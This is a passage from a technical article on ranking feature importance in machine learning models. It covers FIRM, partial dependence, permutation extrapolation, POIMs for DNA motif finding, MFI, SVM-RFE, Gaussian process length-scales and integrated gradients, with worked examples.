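g = (2/γ²) × [ α₁ exp(−‖z₁‖²/γ²) z₁ + … + αₙ exp(−‖zₙ‖²/γ²) zₙ ]

Here z₁, …, zₙ are the training examples and α₁, …, αₙ are their signed weights. The exponential factors make examples far from the mean contribute little.

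The approximation can be poor when the model curves strongly within the range of the data. For example, suppose a machine has two training examples, at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), with weights 1 and −1 and γ² = 2, and the inputs are independent with variance 1. The formula gives 1.21 for the first input, but the exact FIRM is 0.45. The approximation even exceeds the maximum possible FIRM, which is the standard deviation of the whole score, 0.48. The score is steep at the mean but flattens out within about one standard deviation, and the tangent at the mean does not capture this flattening. Like the fitted line, the tangent gives 0 for a U-shaped effect centred on the mean.

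The covariance matrix also has to come from data. With 100 inputs it has 5,050 distinct entries, and a sample of a few hundred examples estimates many of them badly. Zien and colleagues recommend shrinkage, which blends the sample covariance matrix S with a simpler target matrix T:

Σ ≈ (1 − λ)S + λT

Schäfer and Strimmer's method sets λ to the value between 0 and 1 that minimises the expected squared error. If T keeps the variances and sets all covariances to zero, shrinkage moves every estimated correlation towards zero. For example, if a model uses only one input, and an unused input with variance 1 has a sample correlation of 0.9 with it, λ = 0.2 reduces the unused input's estimated FIRM score from 0.9 to 0.72 times the used input's score.

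### The partial dependence version

Greenwell and colleagues use the partial dependence curve, which avoids conditional averages. For each of the feature's k distinct values, they set the whole column to that value in a copy of the training data, run the model and average the predictions.

A numerical feature's score is the standard deviation of these k averages, calculated with k − 1 as the divisor. A categorical feature's score is a quarter of the range, based on the rule of thumb that the range of a small or medium-sized sample is about four standard deviations.

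The rule fits binary features badly. Setting all eight patients to "smokes" gives an average score of 18, and setting them all to "does not smoke" gives 14. The importance of smoking then depends on how the analyst stores the variable:

| Measure of the importance of smoking | Value |
|---|---|
| FIRM | 4 |
| Standard deviation of partial dependence over the eight patients | 2 |
| Greenwell and colleagues, smoking stored as a number | 2.8 |
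| Greenwell and colleagues, smoking stored as a category | 1 |

The standard deviation over k distinct values also gives a rare value as much weight as a common one. Greenwell and colleagues warn that outliers can cause abnormally large swings in the curve, and suggest the median absolute deviation as a more robust measure of spread. Scholbeck, Molnar and colleagues (2019) restate the measure in *Sampling, Intervention, Prediction, Aggregation* using the standard deviation over all n observations, which weights each value by its frequency.

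Greenwell and colleagues illustrated the method with house sales in Ames, Iowa. They trained gradient boosted trees, a model that adds up many small decision trees, to predict the logarithm of the sale price from 79 predictors. The model explained about 92% of the variance in cross-validation. Its built-in importance scores, which add up how much each predictor improves the trees' splits, ranked overall quality first, then neighbourhood, then above-ground living area. The partial dependence measure gave the same top three, but with neighbourhood and living area swapped. The order of those two means little, because the measure uses different formulas for categorical predictors, such as neighbourhood, and numeric ones, such as living area.

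The method is most useful for models with no built-in importance scores. Greenwell and colleagues combined the boosted trees and a random forest into a single predictor, ranked its inputs the same way, and again found the same top three. However, nobody knows the correct ranking for the Ames data, so agreement between methods is weak evidence of accuracy.

In a simulated test, only five of ten inputs affected the target, and the measure ranked those five highest in a trained neural network. Two older methods based on the network's connection weights each ranked an input that had no effect above one that did. But the ten inputs were independent, and partial dependence and conditional averages agree in that case.

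### Conditional and marginal averages

The partial dependence version replaces FIRM's conditional average with a marginal one, which ignores correlation between the inputs. In the patient data, smokers have three drinks a day on average and non-smokers have one. The conditional averages keep this difference in drinking, so they differ by 8 points, 4 from smoking and 4 from the extra drinks. Partial dependence gives both groups the overall average of two drinks, leaving only the 4 points from smoking. More data would not remove this gap, because the two versions estimate different quantities.

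The choice between partial and conditional dependence can determine whether a feature has any importance. Wilming and colleagues derived both curves for a classifier with two correlated inputs, one of which had no association with the target and only cancelled noise in the other. The partial dependence curve of that input slopes, while its conditional curve is flat. Following Apley and Zhu, they call the conditional curve an M-plot, or "marginal plot". The name is confusing because partial dependence uses the marginal distribution of the other inputs.

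Partial dependence also requires predictions for combinations of inputs that may never occur. In the patient data, the model has to score a smoker who does not drink and a non-smoker who has four drinks a day. Group averages and fitted lines use only the scores of real patients. Shuffling a column for permutation importance creates the same kind of combination. In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) give the example of a model that includes both sex and pregnancy, where shuffling pregnancy status produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women.

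### Extrapolation

A model extrapolates when it makes predictions far from its training data, where nothing has forced it to be accurate. To measure the effect on importance rankings, Hooker and Mentch simulated a target from ten inputs, each uniform between 0 and 1:

y = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + 0x₆ + 0.5x₇ + 0.8x₈ + 1.2x₉ + 1.5x₁₀ + noise

They drew 2,000 observations, trained random forests, neural networks and linear models, and ranked the inputs by permutation importance. With independent inputs, all three kinds of model gave the correct order. They then gave x₁ and x₂ a correlation of 0.9. The forests and networks now ranked these two above x₃, x₄ and x₅, which have the same coefficient, and often above x₉, which has a larger one. The linear models still ranked the inputs correctly. Shuffling was therefore misleading only when the inputs were correlated and the model was flexible.

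In a variant with smaller coefficients on x₁ and x₂, the error disappeared in larger samples when the correlation was weak. When the correlation was strong, the error shrank but remained even with 5,000 observations.

A smaller simulation shows how the error arises in a forest. The target depends only on x₁, and x₂ is an irrelevant input whose correlation with x₁ is 0.9. The data lie along the diagonal of a square, so the corner with high x₁ and low x₂ is empty. Each tree predicts the average target of the training examples in one rectangle. A rectangle that covers the empty corner must also include some training examples, and in some trees these have low x₁ and low x₂. Those trees predict a low target in the corner even though x₁ is high there. Shuffling x₂ moves some examples into the corner and changes the forest's predictions for them, so x₂ seems to matter.

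Neural networks fail differently. Hooker and Mentch trained 100 networks on data of this kind and found that their predictions varied much more away from the diagonal. This arbitrary variation also increases apparent importance. The forests' partial dependence curves also suggested too large an effect for x₂, and the networks' curves varied widely between training runs. A 2021 version of the paper, with Zhou as a third author, is titled *Unrestricted Permutation Forces Extrapolation*.

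Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, repeated the ten-input test. The importance estimates from forests were again too high for x₁ and x₂, but those from the neural networks, which fitted the data almost perfectly, were about the same as when the inputs were independent. The problem with networks may therefore depend on how well they are trained.

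Their comparison also mixes the effect of extrapolation errors with the effect of how importance is defined. They take the correct importance of x₁ to be the rise in error when x₁ is redrawn from its distribution given the other inputs. This value falls from 0.167 to 0.033 when the correlation rises from 0 to 0.9, while ordinary shuffling still gives about 0.167 for a linear model. The linear model extrapolates correctly here, so the gap comes from the difference in definition.

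Borgonovo and colleagues' results on real data are clearer evidence of extrapolation. They fitted a linear regression with pairwise products of the inputs to the Boston housing data, which has 506 entries and 13 features. The model explained about 92% of the variance on test data. Shuffling the share of land zoned for large lots raised the squared error by about 220. The variance of house values is 84, so the model did far worse on the shuffled data than one that predicts the average value for every home. When they restricted the shuffling to plausible combinations, the feature's importance fell to 0.72 and it no longer ranked first.

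SHAP values for the same regression were just as extreme. For a home worth 8.8 thousand dollars, which the model valued at 6.0, SHAP assigned the property tax rate a contribution of 448. The calculation included artificial versions of the home, one of which the model valued at about minus 1,000.

Extrapolation had much less effect on a random forest trained on the same data. The forest's predictions are averages of observed targets, so they cannot leave the observed range, whereas the regression uses products of inputs, which can push its predictions far outside that range.

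To restrict the shuffling, Borgonovo and colleagues convert each feature to a normal scale according to its ranks, predict it from the other features, shuffle only the prediction errors, and convert the results back. They prove that the new points follow the original distribution if the features are jointly normal after the conversion. In the ten-input test, the method came close to the correct values for linear models and networks, but its estimates varied more for forests. It also needs an additional model for every feature. Their second method, which uses artificial copies called knockoffs, still gave the zoning feature an importance of 54.

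### Software and practice

In *Variable Importance Plots*, an article on the R package vip, Greenwell and Boehmke (2020) cite Zien and colleagues for the partial dependence version. They acknowledge that partial dependence can be highly misleading when features depend on each other. They mention accumulated local effects, the basis of Zhu and Apley's measure, as a possible replacement, but had not tested them for this purpose. To handle interactions, they consider it safest always to use individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves, one for each example. These curves keep opposite effects from cancelling but evaluate the model on the same unlikely inputs as partial dependence.

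The package's manual, Greenwell and Boehmke (2026), also titled *Variable Importance Plots*, still lists partial dependence and ICE curves as the options for this measure. Its note on misleading results covers interactions but not correlation. The function returns one score per feature, with no indication of how certain the ranks are.

FIRM, as Zien and colleagues defined it, can be computed with a few lines of code. Group averages need one prediction per example, and the same predictions serve every feature, so a dataset of 1,460 houses and 79 features needs 1,460 predictions. Partial dependence at ten values per feature needs about 1.15 million. If the inputs are independent and both measures weight feature values the same way, the two agree apart from sampling error, so a large gap between them is a sign that the feature is correlated with other inputs.

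## Ranking features in kernel machines

Biologists use classifiers to find functional sites in DNA, such as splice sites, where a cell cuts a gene's transcript and joins the useful pieces. The input is a string of the letters A, C, G and T, and the natural features are substrings at particular positions. These features overlap, so they are strongly correlated. For example, any sequence with GATTACA at position 10 also has GATT at position 10 and TACA at position 13.

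### String kernels

The weighted degree kernel compares two sequences of equal length by counting the substrings, up to a maximum length, that both have at the same position. A support vector machine with this kernel has a score that is a sum of substring weights:

s(x) = b + Σ w(y, i)

The sum runs over every substring y that occurs in x at position i. A string kernel therefore provides a weight for each feature, unlike a Gaussian kernel. *POIMs* (Sonnenburg, Zien and colleagues, 2008) puts the number of features at roughly 10¹⁴ for sequences of 100 letters and substrings of up to 20 letters. Only substrings that occur in the training data can have nonzero weights, so the list is short enough to store. The large feature set improves accuracy. On human acceptor splice sites, such a machine reached an area under the precision-recall curve of 54.4%, compared with 16.2% for a Markov chain model.

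Sorting the weights still does not give a meaningful ranking, because different sets of weights can produce the same classifier. Suppose a model for two-letter sequences adds 1 if the first letter is A, and another 1 if the whole sequence is AC. A weight of 0 on A, 2 on AC, and 1 each on AA, AG and AT gives every sequence the same score as before. A ties with AC under the first set but ranks below it under the second.

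### Positional oligomer importance matrices

Sonnenburg and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by ranking substrings by their effect on the score. A positional oligomer importance matrix (POIM) has an entry for each substring z, or oligomer, at each position j:

POIM(z, j) = E[s(X) | z at position j] − E[s(X)]

This is the conditional expected score from the definition of FIRM, minus the overall average. The expectation is over random sequences, which Sonnenburg and colleagues generated by drawing each letter independently.

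For a substring that occurs with probability p, let q₁ be the average score when it is present and q₀ the average when it is absent. Then the POIM entry is (1 − p)(q₁ − q₀) and the signed FIRM is (q₁ − q₀)√(p(1 − p)), so

FIRM = POIM × √(p/(1 − p))

Zien and colleagues print the reciprocal of this factor, but their algebra gives the version above. The table shows both measures for the two-letter model, with all four letters equally likely.

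| Feature | Weight in the two versions | POIM | FIRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| A at position 1 | 1 or 0 | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| AC at position 1 | 1 or 2 | 1.69 | 0.44 |
| C at position 2 | 0 in both | 0.19 | 0.11 |

The two measures rank different features first. AC raises the score more when it is present, but it occurs in only one sequence in 16, and FIRM accounts for that rarity. With equally likely letters, the conversion factor depends only on the substring's length, falling from 0.58 for one letter to 0.008 for seven. POIM and FIRM therefore rank substrings of the same length in the same order, but a ranking that mixes lengths depends heavily on which measure is used.

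Computing a POIM from its definition would require scoring every possible sequence, and there are 4¹⁰⁰ sequences of length 100. Zien, Philips and Sonnenburg (2007) showed how to avoid this in *Computing Positional Oligomer Importance Matrices (POIMs)*. Because the score is a sum, the entry for z is also a sum, of each weight w(y, i) times the change in the probability of y when z is present. If letters are independent, a substring that does not overlap z has the same probability either way and drops out. A substring that overlaps z but disagrees with it on a shared letter cannot occur alongside it, so its conditional probability is zero. The remaining terms for one substring can reuse those computed for shorter and longer ones. The output still grows fourfold with each letter added to z, and at length 10 it has about a million entries per position.

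### Planted motifs

A motif is a short pattern with a biological function. To test whether FIRM could recover one, Zien and colleagues generated random DNA sequences and planted GATTACA in half of them, at positions centred on 35 with a standard deviation of 7. They replaced one letter in each planted copy with a random letter, because real motifs vary from copy to copy. This left about a quarter of the copies intact. They then trained a support vector machine on 2,500 sequences with the motif and 2,500 without it, using a string kernel that also counts matches at shifted positions.

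The motif, GATTACA, was not apparent from the machine's weights. Its weight changed erratically from one position to the next, and the weights of substrings that differed from it by one or two letters looked random. FIRM ranked GATTACA first at positions between 20 and 50, and substrings that differed from it by one letter also stood out from unrelated ones.

The weight of the intact motif, GATTACA, is unreliable because the motif is rare. About 625 training sequences contained it, spread over dozens of positions, so even the most common position had only about 36 copies. Shorter pieces are more dependable because more of them survived. A given three-letter piece was intact in 68% of the planted copies, so the machine placed its weight on such pieces. A sequence that contains GATTACA contains all of them, so its expected score is high even if the motif's own weight is close to zero.

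Zien and colleagues add that FIRM can identify motifs that appear in no training example, but this experiment does not test that claim, since hundreds of examples contained the exact motif. The same property can produce false leads. Sonnenburg and colleagues found that when a motif's position varies by more than its own length, the POIM also ranks two back-to-back copies of the motif as important, because the score adds up over both copies whether or not any real sequence contains them together.

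In an earlier test, Sonnenburg and colleagues planted GATTACA at position 10 and AGTAGTG at position 30, then replaced 0, 2, 4 or 5 letters of each. They looked for the motifs with a differential POIM. For each substring length and position, it takes the largest entry and subtracts the larger of the two corresponding values for the substrings one letter shorter that fit inside that stretch. A high value means that the extra letter adds importance. This method found the correct length of seven with up to two letters replaced. With four or five replaced, it favoured shorter substrings but was still closer to the truth than the raw weights.

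On real data, POIMs recovered several known signals. Sonnenburg and colleagues trained a machine on 100,000 sequences around potential acceptor splice sites in the worm *C. elegans*. GGTAAGT and AGGTAAG were among the top seven-letter substrings about 43 letters before the site. They match the known signal at the other end of the removed piece, which in worm genes is often 40 to 50 letters from the acceptor site.

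Reading only the top of a ranking can miss relevant features. In a model of the sites where fruit fly genes begin, the best match to a known control signal, AGACGTG, ranked 1,024th among the 16,384 possible seven-letter substrings, although its importance was half that of the first-ranked substring. The region is rich in C and G, and many substrings made mostly of those letters ranked higher.

### The Boolean formula

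In their experiment with the formula "x₁, or neither x₁ nor x₂", Zien and colleagues used a polynomial kernel of degree 2, which provides weights for the three input variables and their pairwise products when the inputs are 0 or 1. They said this degree was too low for the machine to learn the formula, but the formula is itself a polynomial of degree 2, since 1 − x₂ + x₁x₂ equals 1 where the formula is true and 0 where it is false.

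With the kernel (x·z)² and labels of 1 and −1, the support vector machine with the widest margin has the score

s = 1 + (2/3)x₁ − 2x₂ + (4/3)x₁x₂

This machine classifies all eight cases correctly. Its score equals the label except when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, where the score is 1.67 and the label is 1. This still satisfies the support vector machine's margin constraint, which only requires scores on the correct side to be at least 1 in magnitude.

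Zien and colleagues report the same value, 1.67, but for the opposite case, x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1. They also name "x₁ and not x₂" as the top feature. For the score above, "x₂ and not x₁" has the largest FIRM in absolute value, at −0.96, followed by the two single variables at 0.67 and −0.67, so they probably swapped the variables in print. If so, FIRM ranks the same feature first for the machine as for the true labels, even though the machine has no weight for it.

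### From matrices to motifs

A table with a million rows per position is too large for a biologist to read, so *SVM2Motif* (Vidovic, Görnitz and colleagues, 2015) automated the search for motifs. It starts with a candidate motif, which consists of a table with the probability of each letter at each place, a starting position, and a spread around that position. The candidate defines a simple scoring function with its own POIM. The method adjusts the candidate to minimize the squared error between this POIM and that of the trained machine. For long motifs, it divides the candidate into overlapping pieces of two or three letters, so that it needs only small matrices.

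The fit can get stuck in a local optimum, so the starting guess matters. Vidovic and colleagues took their starting guess from the differential POIM. In a test with the planted motif CCTATA, they still recovered the motif when each of its letters had a 60% chance of being mutated. At 70%, the support vector machine stopped classifying well, and the method failed too. In another test, they recovered a motif of 200 letters.

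The SVM2Motif paper also compares its method with MEME, a standard motif finder, on human splice sites with a known motif. Its measure of reconstruction quality is 100 for an exact match. With the motif length fixed at 20 letters, SVM2Motif scored between 97.7 and 98.6, and MEME between 88.8 and 90.4.

This comparison has some weaknesses. The scale is compressed, because a guess that gives all four letters equal probability scores 62.5 at a position where only one letter ever occurs. Vidovic and colleagues also filled in two letters of the motif by hand. Every sequence in the data, with or without a splice site, had A and G at those positions, so a classifier could not use them to tell the classes apart. No importance measure applied to the classifier can be expected to find these letters, even though they are essential to the biological signal.

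Vidovic, Kloft and colleagues (2017), in *ML2Motif*, extended the approach to any model. They score random sequences with the model and average the scores of those that contain a given substring, instead of deriving the POIM from a string kernel's weights. In a synthetic test, 1,000 sequences were enough to come within 0.001 of the exact matrix.

They also simplified the fitting problem and offered a proof that it is convex, which would rule out misleading local solutions. The proof fails because it treats products of letter probabilities as linear, but the new fit did work better in practice. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of the reconstruction quality over ten repetitions on human splice sites, with 30,000 training sequences.

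| Method | Quality |
|---|---|
| Exact POIM, original fit | 97.05 ± 0.09 |
| Exact POIM, new fit | 99.39 ± 0.08 |
| Sampled POIM, new fit | 99.54 ± 0.02 |

Most of the gain came from the new fit, and sampling did not reduce accuracy. MEME did not finish within 20 hours on this many sequences, but it scored 94.70 with 6,000.

### The Measure of Feature Importance

The sampling method comes from a more general proposal. Vidovic, Müller and colleagues (2016), in *Feature Importance Measure for Non-linear Learning Algorithms*, defined the Measure of Feature Importance (MFI) as

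MFI(t) = E[s(X) φ(X) | f(X) = t]

The new element is φ, the "explanation mode", a function that converts an input into the form the explanation should take. It allows the same formula to serve two purposes:

- To explain one prediction, φ is set to 1, f is a part of the input such as a pixel, and t is that pixel's value in the example. MFI is then the conditional expected score q_f(t).
- To explain the whole model, the condition on f is dropped, and φ(X) is the input itself or a list of the substrings it contains.

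In practice, the analyst draws random inputs, keeps those with f(X) = t, and averages s times φ. The estimator that Vidovic and colleagues print also subtracts the product of the averages of s and φ, which makes the result a covariance. The covariance is useful for explaining a whole model, but it is always 0 when φ is 1. The version in *ML2Motif* omits the subtraction.

The covariance version, POIM and FIRM differ only in how they adjust for rarity. For a substring that occurs with probability p, the covariance is p times the POIM entry, and dividing the covariance by the feature's standard deviation gives FIRM. In the two-letter model, the covariance is 0.23 for A, 0.11 for AC and 0.05 for C.

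A covariance detects only linear association, so Vidovic and colleagues also defined a kernel version:

kernel MFI(t) = Cov[k(s(X), s(·)), l(φ(X), φ(·)) | f(X) = t]

Here k measures the similarity of two scores and l the similarity of two explanation features. The size of this quantity is the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a general measure of statistical dependence that Gretton and colleagues proposed in 2005. Estimating it takes three steps:

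1. Draw n inputs and run the model on each.
2. Fill one n × n table with the similarity of the scores for every pair of inputs, and another with the similarity of their features.
3. Centre both tables so that every row and column averages zero, multiply them entry by entry, and add up the products.

The total is large when inputs with similar scores also tend to have similar values of the feature. With Gaussian kernels and unlimited data, it is zero only if the score and the feature are independent. It can therefore detect a U-shaped effect, which a covariance can miss.

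The tables make large samples slow to process, since doubling n quadruples the number of entries. Vidovic and colleagues describe the growth in running time as "almost exponential". In their experiment, the result had nearly stopped changing by 215 samples. They considered 500 to 2,000 samples a good range and used 1,000.

A test of kernel MFI used a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, trained on the USPS collection of handwritten digits. The most important pixels for the digit three included those that would close its left side and turn it into an eight. Blurring pixels from most to least important reduced the machine's performance much faster than blurring them in random order.

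However, the experiment compared the kernel MFI ranking only with a random order, which is easy to beat. Digit images have blank borders, so a ranking that put the central pixels first would probably also do better than chance. The experiment shows that kernel MFI contains some information about the model, but not that it ranks pixels better than FIRM or permutation importance.

### Can MFI find pure interactions?

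Vidovic and colleagues say that MFI can detect features that matter only through their interactions with others, but whether it can depends on the explanation mode. In the earlier example s = x₁x₂, with inputs of −1 or 1, the whole distribution of the score, not just its average, is the same for both values of x₁. So if φ(X) is x₁ alone, kernel MFI is zero, as is every other measure of dependence between x₁ and the score.

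If φ(X) is the pair (x₁, x₂), kernel MFI is above zero because the pair determines the score. But this single value doesn't rank x₁ against x₂, and the analyst still has to know which inputs to combine, as with pair features in FIRM. A mode that covers the whole image shows only that the score depends on the image in some way.

The kernel version has an advantage with other input distributions. If x₁ and x₂ are Gaussian with mean zero, FIRM is still zero, but the score varies more when x₁ is far from zero. Kernel MFI can detect that change in spread from x₁ alone. The version without kernels cannot detect it, and *ML2Motif* acknowledges that its sampled measure does not account for nonlinear correlations between features.

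### Recursive elimination

A more common way to rank features with a support vector machine (SVM) is recursive feature elimination (SVM-RFE). *Mathematical Modeling and Computational Prediction of High-Risk Types of Human Papillomaviruses* describes the method as training a linear SVM, scoring each feature by its squared weight, removing the feature with the lowest score, and training again on the rest. These steps repeat until no features remain, and features removed later rank higher.

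Ranking features by the weights of a support vector machine requires standardised inputs, as any ranking by weights does. Standardising does not solve the problem of correlated inputs. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are near-duplicates, and a machine with only one of them would give it a weight of 1. Because a support vector machine penalises squared weights, it gives each about 0.5 when both are present. A third, independent input x₃ with a weight of 0.6 then ranks above both, although it would rank below either one alone.

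The squared weights are then 0.25, 0.25 and 0.36, and the method removes one of the duplicates, say x₁. After retraining, x₂ has a weight of about 1, so x₃ is removed next. The final order is x₂, x₃, x₁. Retraining correctly puts the shared signal first, but two almost identical features end up at opposite ends of the ranking by chance. This ranking is acceptable for choosing a small set of measurements to collect, but misleading about how important x₁ is.

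The method also needs a weight for every input, which a Gaussian kernel does not provide. *A Machine Learning Approach to Monitor the Emergence of Late Intrauterine Growth* works around this by expanding the kernel into an infinite series of polynomial terms and deriving each feature's contribution from the series.

### Length-scales in Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a kernel method that gives a probability distribution over functions. Its average prediction has the same form as a kernel machine's score. The usual kernel has a separate length-scale ℓⱼ for each input:

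k(x, z) = σ² exp(−½ Σ (xⱼ − zⱼ)²/ℓⱼ²)

A very large length-scale ℓⱼ makes differences in input j irrelevant to the similarity, so predictions barely change along that input. Automatic relevance determination (ARD) learns the length-scales from the data and ranks inputs by 1/ℓⱼ. *Sparsity by Default* (Cai, 2026), a survey of ARD, calls it the standard way to select inputs in these models.

Training chooses the length-scales that make the observed targets most probable, averaged over all the functions the kernel allows. A short length-scale allows more varied functions and so spreads probability over more possible datasets. For an irrelevant input, this extra flexibility makes the observed targets less probable without improving the fit, so training lengthens the scale. In Cai's example, with 120 observations and one relevant input out of two, the length-scales were about 1.7 for the relevant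 input and 140 for the other.

ARD is much less reliable at ranking inputs that all matter. Piironen and Vehtari (2015), in *Projection predictive model selection for Gaussian processes*, simulated a target as the sum of eight sine curves, one for each input, plus noise. The first curve was almost a straight line over the range of the data, and the last completed a full wave. They scaled each curve to a variance of 1 and drew the inputs independently, so every input has a FIRM of 1 in the true function.

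One study trained a Gaussian process on 300 points from each of 200 simulated datasets. On average, automatic relevance determination (ARD) rated inputs with nearly linear effects far below those with wavy effects. ARD ranks inputs with shorter length-scales higher, but a length-scale describes how quickly the function bends, and a Gaussian process can fit a steep line with a long length-scale by increasing the kernel variance σ². A small ripple can therefore outrank a large linear trend. Standardising the inputs does not help, since all eight already had the same distribution.

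Piironen and Vehtari proposed measuring the effect on predictions instead. Their method leaves out one input, fits a smaller model to the full model's predictions, and measures how much the two models' predictions differ. On the same simulated data, leaving out any of the eight inputs caused about the same error on average. In *Variable selection for Gaussian processes via sensitivity analysis*, Paananen, Piironen and colleagues (2017) ranked inputs by how predictions change close to the training points. They found that this method selected variables more consistently than ARD and gave better predictions.

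Cai identifies further problems with length-scales. Training from different starting points can reach different local optima, which can imply different rankings. The data also constrain the predictions much more tightly than they constrain the length-scales. For a related kernel with one length-scale, Zhang proved in 2004 that data from a bounded region can determine the ratio of the variance to the length-scale, but neither of them separately. Two training runs can therefore produce models with nearly identical predictions but visibly different length-scales. According to Cai, the order of the inputs is often more stable than the length-scale values.

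Weak inputs are the hardest to rank. Using 150 observations, Cai added increasing numbers of irrelevant inputs to three relevant ones. The two strongest still ranked clearly above the irrelevant inputs with a total of 40 inputs, but the weakest was almost indistinguishable from them. One safeguard is to add an artificial input of pure noise and trust only the inputs that rank well above it. Cai still recommends ARD for small datasets with up to about twenty inputs, but advises using a prediction-based measure when some effects are linear and others are not.

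## Ranking features in neural networks

A variable such as rainfall means the same thing in every row of a dataset, but the pixel in row 50 and column 80 may show a dog's ear in one photograph and the sky in the next. In a text, the tenth token (a word or part of a word) can likewise be anything. Most rankings for image and language networks are therefore local, meaning that they order the pixels of one image, or the tokens of one text, by their effect on one prediction. A global ranking is usually an average of many local ones.

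Such an average is useful only if the features line up across inputs, as they do in small, centred images such as handwritten digits. For other inputs, analysts can group features by role. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added up the importance of the tokens in each part of a prompt, such as the instructions and the task description, and compared the totals across models. Analysts can also define a meaningful feature in advance. *Determining the Relevance of Features for Deep Neural Networks* (Reimers, Runge and Denzler) infers whether such a feature matters to a network's learned function as a whole, without retraining the network or using its gradients. The method gives a yes or no for each feature, not a ranking.

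### From local scores to a global ranking

Goldwasser and Hooker point out that most global importance scores are averages of scores for single examples. Permutation importance, for instance, averages the rise in loss over the examples. The ranking can depend on whether the analyst averages signed values, absolute values or squares.

In the model s = x₁ + x₂, each input's contribution, measured from a baseline of zero, equals its value. In four examples, x₁ is 4 once and 0 otherwise, while x₂ alternates between 1.5 and −1.5.

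| Global score | x₁ | x₂ | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1 | 0 | x₁ |
| Average absolute value | 1 | 1.5 | x₂ |
| Root of the average square | 2 | 1.5 | x₁ |

Positive and negative contributions cancel in the signed average, so x₂ gets 0. The absolute average counts both in full. Squaring gives extra weight to rare, large contributions, so x₁ ranks first again.

All three are used. *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction* (2026) uses the size of the signed average to play down features whose effect changes direction, and the absolute average to find the most active features. According to *φ-Table* (2025), the absolute average is the usual choice for SHAP. The signed average would be useless for ranking features by SHAP because Lundberg and Lee measure contributions relative to the average prediction, which makes each feature's SHAP values average to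 zero over the input distribution, whatever the model.

*CIMLA* (2023) scores a feature by the root mean square of its SHAP values. For a linear model with independent inputs of variance 1, this score and FIRM both equal the absolute value of the feature's weight. The two also agree for any model that sums separate functions of independent inputs, because each SHAP value is then the expected score given that feature's value, minus the overall average score.

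Within a single prediction, squared scores and absolute scores rank features in the same order. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) found that ranking pixels by squared scores improved every basic method it tested, but the results were only slightly better than a random ranking. Averaging the squares of many noisy estimates for the same image helped much more, and the paper could not attribute that gain to squaring alone.

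### Integrated gradients

Multiplying an input's value by its gradient (the derivative of the score with respect to that input) seems a natural way to measure its contribution in a linear model, where the gradient is the input's weight. The method fails when the score levels off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a one-input network whose score equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 beyond that. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although the score is 1 higher than at x = 0.

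Their method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x:

IGⱼ(x) = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ [∂s/∂xⱼ at the point x′ + α(x − x′)] dα

The variable α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. In the one-input example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this average by the distance between the baseline and the input, 2, gives a contribution of 1, the full change in score.

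The contributions always add up to the difference between the input's score and the baseline's. In practice, the analyst averages the gradient at evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to come within 5% of the exact result, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend checking the sum against the difference in scores and adding points if the two don't approximately match.

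Averaging the absolute values of integrated gradients can detect interactions that FIRM misses. For s = x₁x₂, with inputs of −1 or 1 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients assign each input half the score, either 0.5 or −0.5. The signed average and FIRM are both 0 for each input, but the absolute average is 0.5.

The attributions also depend on the path from the baseline to the input. For the score min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients follows a straight line and gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller input all along that line. Shapley values average over both orders of switching the inputs to their actual values. They give each input half the credit, because the score rises only when the second input is switched. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable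 inputs equally, but they concede that preferring its result to the Shapley split is "somewhat subjective".

The baseline affects the ranking more directly. An input that equals its baseline value always gets a score of zero, so with a black baseline, the pixels of a black cat rank last by absolute score. In the four-example model above, changing the baseline of x₁ from 0 to 1, the average value of x₁, raises its average absolute score to 1.5, which ties it with x₂.

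Text has no obvious equivalent of a black image to use as a baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues replaced each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it in the network, with zeros. They argued that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) objects that models trained to predict the next token never learn to treat a zero embedding as missing information. The model it describes learned to fill in masked tokens, so the mask is a suitable baseline.

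Despite these choices, integrated gradients can reveal faults in a network. In a network that predicted the activity of molecules, Sundararajan and colleagues noticed that several atoms received identical contributions even though they had different neighbours. This happened because a flaw in the network's design kept it from fully combining information about atoms with information about their bonds.

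Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Samek and colleagues describe, works backwards from the network's output score. Each unit divides its share of the score, called its relevance, among the units below it according to their contributions (activation times connecting weight). Under the simplest rule, a unit with a relevance of 8 whose inputs contributed 3 and 1 passes back 6 and 2. The method needs only one backward pass, but Sundararajan and colleagues show that two networks that compute the same function can receive different LRP scores, so the ranking partly depends on how the network is built.

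### Kernel MFI on a convolutional network

Kernel MFI measures the statistical dependence between a model's score and its input. It needs no gradients and can produce a global ranking directly. Vidovic and colleagues applied it to a small convolutional network that they trained on the same USPS digits as their support vector machine. The network slid ten filters of 8 by 4 pixels across the whole image, kept the largest value in each small block, and passed the results through a layer of 100 units to two outputs.

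The highest-ranked pixels included those that would turn a three into an eight, as they did for the support vector machine. Blurring pixels in ranked order also reduced the network's performance faster than blurring them at random. Kernel MFI uses only a model's outputs, so it can be used to compare any two models in this way. Here it suggests that the network and the support vector machine relied on the same part of the image.

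As in the support vector machine test, the ranking was compared only with a random order, which weakens the evidence. The ranking also relies on the digits being centred. If the threes appeared in different places, the gap that separates a three from an eight would fall on different pixels, and no single pixel would stand out. Vidovic and colleagues tested explanations of single predictions only on support vector machines.

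### Networks trained to rank features

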